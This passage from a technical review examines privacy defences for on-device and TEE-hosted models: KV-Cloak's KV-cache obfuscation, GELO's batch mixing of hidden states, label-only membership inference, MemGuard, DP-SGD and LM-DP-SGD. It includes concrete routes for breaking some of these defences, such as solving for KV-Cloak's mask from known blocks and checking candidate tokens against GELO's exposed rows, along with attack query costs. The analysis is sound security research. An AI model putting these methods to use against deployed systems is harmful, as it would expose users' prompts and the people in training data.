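KV-Cloak does not store $\hat{P}$, so it makes each token's mask row identifiable by putting numbers in $A$ that are larger than any entry in the keys. Suppose two tokens have the keys (5, -2) and (1, 3), and the mask rows are (30, 0) and (0, 30). After masking and shuffling, the rows might be (1, 33) and (35, -2). The large number in second place shows that the top row contains the second mask row, and subtracting it gives (1, 3). The tokens can stay in shuffled order because rotary encoding has already built their positions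 into the keys and attention sums the results over all tokens.

$M$ rotates pairs of numbers, which is compatible with rotary encoding, so the developer can build it into the model's weights in advance.

Luo and colleagues ran their own inversion, collision and injection attacks against the protected cache. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the protection reduced the calibrated collision attack's ROUGE-L score from 0.99 to 0.002 and the injection attack's from 0.32 to zero. It left accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, unchanged to three decimal places for all six models. Adding random noise to the cache instead cut LLaMA-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 0.668 to 0.283.

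The processing took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or 0.45% of the time the model took to read the prompt. Ordinary encryption took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte, but that baseline looks slow, since the development board in the TZ-LLM tests decrypted weights about 27 times as fast.

These attacks were built for an unprotected cache, so they are a weak test of how hard it is to find $S$, $M$ and $A$. Luo and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can submit known text would need on the order of $(b^2d + bd^2) \times b!$ operations, which they call infeasible. Here $b$ is the number of tokens in a block and $d$ is the size of a head. But with $b = 16$ and $d = 128$, the setting they used to measure accuracy, the formula gives about $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which a GPU performing $10^{14}$ per second would finish in 17 hours. The formula leaves out constant factors, so a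 real attack could take much longer, but the safety margin is small. Blocks of 32 tokens would raise the figure to about $10^{41}$.

An attacker may also be able to find the mask without undoing the shuffle. Luo and colleagues choose an $S$ that preserves lengths, to limit rounding errors, and the shuffle preserves lengths too, so neither step changes the sum of the squares of all the numbers in a stored block. An attacker who knows the text in a block can use this sum to write an equation about the mask without guessing the order. For blocks of 16, the mask has 2,048 numbers, so a few thousand known blocks might be enough to solve for it. Luo and colleagues did not test this.

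On a phone, the bigger difficulty is that KV-Cloak protects the cache only in storage. The processor has to undo $S$ and remove $A$ before it can compute attention. An ordinary phone GPU would then hold keys disguised only by the fixed $M$, and a program that read the GPU's local memory could collect them. The current version also works only with floating-point numbers, while developers often compress phone models to integers.

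### GELO: a new mixture for every batch

Belikov and Fedotov's GELO hides hidden states while the GPU is working on them. The TEE takes a batch of $n$ tokens, whose hidden states form the rows of a grid $H$, and picks a random $n$ by $n$ grid $A$. It sends the GPU the mixture $U = AH$. The GPU multiplies this by the public weights $W$, and the TEE undoes the mixing:

$$A^{-1}(UW) = A^{-1}(AHW) = HW$$

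Suppose two tokens have the hidden states (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and $A$ replaces them with their sum and their difference. The GPU receives (4, 2, 1) and (-2, 2, -1). With the weights (3, 1, 2), it returns 16 and -6. Half the sum of these is 5 and half their difference is 11, the correct outputs for the two tokens. Sorting no longer helps, because neither exposed row contains the entries of a single token.

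The TEE picks a new $A$ for every batch, so an attacker cannot combine observations from different batches to recover it. However, the fastest choice of $A$ preserves lengths, so $U^\top U$ equals $H^\top H$, which reveals how the entries of the hidden states vary together. GELO therefore adds "shield" rows of large random numbers to the batch, typically 5% of the total.

Belikov and Fedotov tried several attacks on GELO:

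- Standard methods for separating mixed signals recovered some hidden states almost exactly when the shields were weak. For batches of 256 tokens or more, the top 5% of recovered rows had cosine similarities of about 0.97 or higher. With shields ten times as long as ordinary rows, the figure was below 0.28.
- Knowing up to 100 of a batch's tokens did not help these methods recover the others.
- A neural network trained to undo the mixing did no better than chance in the best-protected settings. With only four texts in the batch and moderate shields, it assigned 41% of its probability to the right hidden states, against 6.5% by chance.
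- Another network tried to identify which texts were in a batch. It did much better than chance in almost every setting. The shields that reduced it to about chance on one set of text representations left it at 54% on another.

GELO barely changes the model's output. At 16-bit precision, Llama 2 7B chose the same next token at least 98.8% of the time. In a test of single multiplications, GELO added 20% to 33% to the running time for batches of up to 4,096 tokens. Most of the extra computation went into generating $A$. A working prototype processed 669 tokens per second, compared with 3,679 without GELO, mainly because of the time spent moving data between GPUs.

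Every original hidden state is some combination of the exposed rows, a simpler property of the mixture that none of these attacks uses. In the example, half the sum of (4, 2, 1) and (-2, 2, -1) is (1, 2, 0), the first token's state, but no combination of them gives (1, 2, 1). An attacker with an open model could run each candidate token through it, check whether the exposed rows can produce the result, and then move on to the next token. In Llama 2 7B each state has 4,096 numbers, so with a batch of 512 tokens the attacker could rule out nearly all wrong candidates, unless rounding blurred the difference. Changing $A$ would not prevent this, and a few shield rows would make little difference, because the batch would need about 4,096 independent rows, including shields, to defeat the check.

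A phone would have trouble filling such a batch because it serves one person and generates a reply one token at a time. Without extra rows, $A$ is a single number, and the GPU receives the token's hidden state multiplied by that number. Belikov and Fedotov found that mixing more texts was the main defence against their neural network, but a phone may have only one conversation to mix.

GELO was designed for data centres, where the TEE is a powerful GPU. It sends only the query, key, value and output multiplications in each attention layer out of the TEE. These make up about a third of Llama 2 7B's arithmetic for short prompts. The rest, along with the KV cache, stays inside. On a phone with 32 MiB of secure memory and no accelerator inside the TEE, that would bring back most of the overhead of running the whole model there.

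## Can membership still be inferred from the output, and can training prevent it?

A TEE can hide all of a skin-cancer app's weights, activations and confidence scores, but the app still has to show its user the predicted label. Whoever holds the phone can request as many labels as they like.

An attack that uses only the predicted label for each record can infer membership more accurately than a white-box attack on a partly hidden model. The AlexNet that Mo and colleagues protected with DarkneTZ labelled 97.0% of its training images correctly but only 43.9% of new ones, so guessing membership from whether the label was correct would have beaten the white-box attack they tested.

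### Asking for the label many times

An attacker can learn more by submitting altered copies of the candidate record. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) uses the label's stability in place of the missing confidence score. If the phone gives a photograph the same label after small changes, the model is probably confident about it, which suggests that the photograph was in the training data.

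For a one-layer classifier with two classes, the connection is exact. If $w$ is the list of weights and $p$ the confidence in the predicted class, the smallest change that flips the label has the size

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert} \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logarithm is the same rescaled confidence that LiRA uses. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected deep networks to behave similarly, and tried three ways of measuring stability:

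- **Small edits.** The attacker rotates the image by a few degrees or shifts it by a pixel or two, and notes which copies keep the correct label. This takes three to nine queries.
- **Random noise.** The attacker adds noise to many copies and counts how many keep the label.
- **Border search.** The attacker starts from an image with a different label and moves it as close to the candidate as possible without changing that label. The remaining distance measures the candidate's stability.

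The table gives balanced accuracies. The repeated-label attack uses the border search for CIFAR-100 and random noise for the other datasets. Location contains records of the places people visited, and Adult contains records of American adults.

| Data | One label per record | Repeated labels | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Texas | 73.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
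| Purchase | 67.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Location | 72.1% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the border search needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the attack on confidence scores. Combining it with small edits did better but took about 12,500 queries. With fewer than 100 queries, the attacks gained about four points over using a single label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated a cost of 25 cents per record on a commercial cloud service. On a phone, the queries are free, and at a tenth of a second each, 2,500 take about four minutes. A TEE could limit the number of queries, but a camera app that classifies 30 frames per second makes 2,500 queries in 83 seconds of ordinary use.

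These models were heavily overfitted, and the figures are averages. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) found that existing label-only attacks were ineffective at low false-positive rates. Its own attack does better, but the attacker must first insert chosen records into the training set. A phone's owner usually cannot do that, unless the developer trains on photographs that users upload. Earlier label-only attacks also needed many queries, but the attack in *OSLO* (2024) needs only one. Hiding the confidence scores still helps protect the people in the training data, because it makes individuals harder to identify reliably, even where average attack accuracy stays high.

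For a language model, label-only access means seeing only the generated text. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) compares three earlier label-only attacks with one that reads the model's token probabilities. In 12 of 16 tests, the label-only attacks scored 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, while the probability-based attack scored 0.58 to 0.83. A newer attack, PETAL, estimates the hidden probabilities. According to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), it relies on the correlation between a token's probability and its similarity in meaning to the model's output.

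### Adding noise to the confidence scores

Some apps need to show a score. A doctor, for example, would treat a 51% warning differently from a 99% one. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) proposed altering the scores slightly to make membership attacks less accurate. The developer trains their own membership attack, and for each query MemGuard searches for a small change to the scores that makes this attack rate "member" and "non-member" about equally likely. The change must keep the same class on top, and the scores must still add up to one.

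MemGuard applies the change only some of the time, so that the average distortion stays within a budget $b$. If the change has size $d$, the sum of the absolute changes to all the scores, the probability of applying it is

$$\min\left(\frac{b}{d},\ 1\right)$$

With a budget of 0.4 and a change of 0.8, for example, MemGuard alters the scores half the time. An attacker could send the same photograph repeatedly and compare the scores, so MemGuard derives the random choice from the photograph itself. The same photograph therefore always gets the same scores.

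On the Location dataset, MemGuard reduced every attack that Jia and colleagues tried to guessing, with an average distortion of about 0.8 out of a maximum of 2. But all of those attacks used the scores, and MemGuard never changes the label. The next table applies the simple label-only formula to the training and test accuracies of the paper's models. CH-MNIST contains images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer.

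| Data | Strongest attack tested, without MemGuard | One label per record (formula), with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| Texas | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| CH-MNIST | 63.3% | 63.5% |

On two of the three data sets, checking the label once works as well against the protected model as the strongest attack tested did against the unprotected one. Choquette-Choo and colleagues confirmed the weakness experimentally. On their Texas model, MemGuard cut the accuracy of the confidence-score attack from 84.0% to 50.0% but left the repeated-label attack at 80.3%. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) also criticises the MemGuard tests for not considering strategic attackers.

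To detect this problem, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest comparing an attack on the scores with the one-label check. If the attack on the scores does much worse, the defence has hidden the leak without removing it. The same comparison would be useful for quantisation that a developer has tuned to lower attack accuracy.

Jia and colleagues intended MemGuard for mobile apps as well as cloud services. In an ordinary app, however, the model writes its true scores to the normal world's memory before MemGuard adds noise to them, so an attacker who controls the operating system can read the originals. Mo and colleagues raised this objection in 2020.

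Adding the noise inside the TEE prevents this. *MLCapsule* (2018) does so in an enclave. *PENETRALIUM* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar step, altering the confidence scores after inference, and runs large models in a small TEE by dividing them into segments that fit. According to its abstract, the TEE runs the model, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that only the sensitive segments run there. If they are right, an attacker could use the exposed segments to build a surrogate and read the surrogate's unaltered scores. In either case, noise that preserves the label does nothing against a label-only attack, and changing the label makes the app wrong more often.

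### Training that limits the effect of each record

The developer has to change the training to reduce what can be inferred from the labels, but ordinary methods of reducing overfitting are unreliable for this. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on shifted copies of its images, which raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed the generalisation gap. But an attack that submitted shifted copies became more accurate, because the model had learned those copies too. Of the methods they tested, only a very strong penalty on large weights and differentially private training consistently reduced leakage, and both greatly reduced the model's accuracy when it was trained from scratch.

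Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the model. The standard method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), dates from 2016. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of training records.
2. Calculate a separate gradient $g$ for each record.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$ to length $C$. This is called clipping.
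4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to $C$.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

The clipping formula is

$$\text{clip}(g) = g \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Even an unusual photograph can therefore shift the total by at most $C$, and the noise is large enough to hide a shift of that size.

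### What the guarantee means for an attacker

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$, called the privacy budget, means stronger protection. The small allowance $\delta$ is often 0.00001.

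Now let $S$ contain every model that would make the attacker answer "member" for a colleague's photograph. If $D$ includes the photograph and $D'$ does not, the left side is the true-positive rate and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members. The limit rises quickly with $\varepsilon$:

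| $\varepsilon$ | Most members caught at 0.1% false positives | At 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 3.0% |

The guarantee covers every record, including the unusual ones that LiRA detects most easily, and every attack, including one that reads all the weights and activations. A developer could therefore run the whole model in the normal world without weakening the training data's protection. However, the guarantee applies to one record at a time, so if a patient contributed five photographs, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that patient is five times as large unless the developer clips each patient's combined contribution.

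### How much accuracy does it cost?

The accuracy lost to differentially private training depends heavily on $\varepsilon$ and on where training starts. Mo and colleagues cite early results in which a three-layer network for handwritten digits lost 5% of its accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 10% at $\varepsilon = 2$. With strong noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by around 20%. In the 2020 experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, matching the accuracy of ordinary training required an $\varepsilon$ above 100, which makes the privacy guarantee almost meaningless.

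Starting from a public model helps a lot. Choquette-Choo and colleagues got their best compromise by pre-training on other images and then fine-tuning with differential privacy, which reduced accuracy very little. The privacy guarantee covers only the records used for fine-tuning.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* questions whether even a modest loss is worthwhile. It argues that an attack is a serious threat only if, among other conditions, at least 95% of the records it flags are members when members make up 10% of the candidates. This requires a true-positive rate at least 171 times the false-positive rate. Leaving aside $\delta$, differential privacy limits that ratio to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so any $\varepsilon$ below about 5.1 rules out such an attack, because $e^{5.1}$ is about 164. If other evidence had already raised the probability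 of membership to 50%, a ratio of 19 would be enough, and ruling it out would take an $\varepsilon$ below 2.9.

The review also argues that membership rarely reveals a hidden attribute with certainty. But it accepts that membership can itself be sensitive, for example if all the records come from an addiction treatment programme.

### More protection for the layers that leak most

DP-SGD adds equally strong noise to every layer, although deeper layers tend to leak more. Meng and colleagues therefore developed LM-DP-SGD, which uses their layer-by-layer attacks on a public shadow data set to limit each layer's contribution to an update. It keeps the total length of each record's clipped gradient the same but gives a smaller share to the layers where the attack made the fewest errors. Because the noise is still equally strong in every layer, it hides these smaller contributions better.

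The method multiplies each layer's usual share by the attack's error rate raised to a power, then rescales the shares. For CIFAR-10, the error rate was 40.4% on the first layer and 26.9% on the eighth. Raising these rates to the power of 3 cuts the eighth layer's share by a factor of 3.4 relative to the first's. Replacing the public photographs with images of house numbers, handwritten digits or faces changed the error rates by less than one percentage point.

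The table gives the attack's accuracy on the most vulnerable layer tested. All the private methods used $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 0.00001$.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | Best other private method | LM-DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 73.1% | 69.8% | 69.4% | 67.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 66.1% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 61.8% |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 72.4% | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.6% |

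LM-DP-SGD improved on DP-SGD by two to three points, but the attack still did much better than guessing. The early layers leaked slightly more in exchange. On CIFAR-100, the attack on the first layer was 52.5% accurate with LM-DP-SGD, compared with 49.7% under DP-SGD and 52.1% with ordinary training. Meng and colleagues do not report results at low false-positive rates.

Test accuracy was within 2% of the best competing private method. There was no comparison with ordinary training, so these results do not show how much accuracy is lost by making training private. On CIFAR-10, training collapsed at $\varepsilon = 3$, and accuracy stopped improving noticeably at around $\varepsilon = 8$, where the formal privacy limit is already very weak. Each training step took about 8% longer than with DP-SGD and needed 37% more GPU memory, but the finished model runs no more slowly on a phone.

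The privacy proof also has a gap. It assumes that the layers' shares reveal nothing private, but LM-DP-SGD calculates them partly from the private batch's gradients. Suppose 100 typical records have gradients of length $C$, split equally between two layers, and the attack's error rates are the same for both layers. Adding one record with a gradient of length $1{,}000C$, all in the first layer, cuts the second layer's share from 0.71 to 0.07 for every record in the batch. If the gradients point the same way, their total changes by more than $60C$, while the noise is designed to hide a change of $C$. Calculating the shares from public data alone would avoid the problem. As published, the method's $\varepsilon$ of 8 describes the amount of noise but does not guarantee the limits in the earlier table.

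### The user's photograph is still exposed

Differentially private training adds noise before the model reaches the phone. The phone then computes the activations for each new photograph without noise, so an attacker who reads them can still try to reconstruct the photograph.

If the phone fine-tunes the model on the user's photographs, they become training records, and DP-SGD can limit what the updated weights reveal about them. But the phone has to calculate each gradient before clipping it and adding noise. Unless those steps run inside the TEE, an attacker who controls the operating system could read the original gradients, just as they could read the scores before MemGuard altered them.
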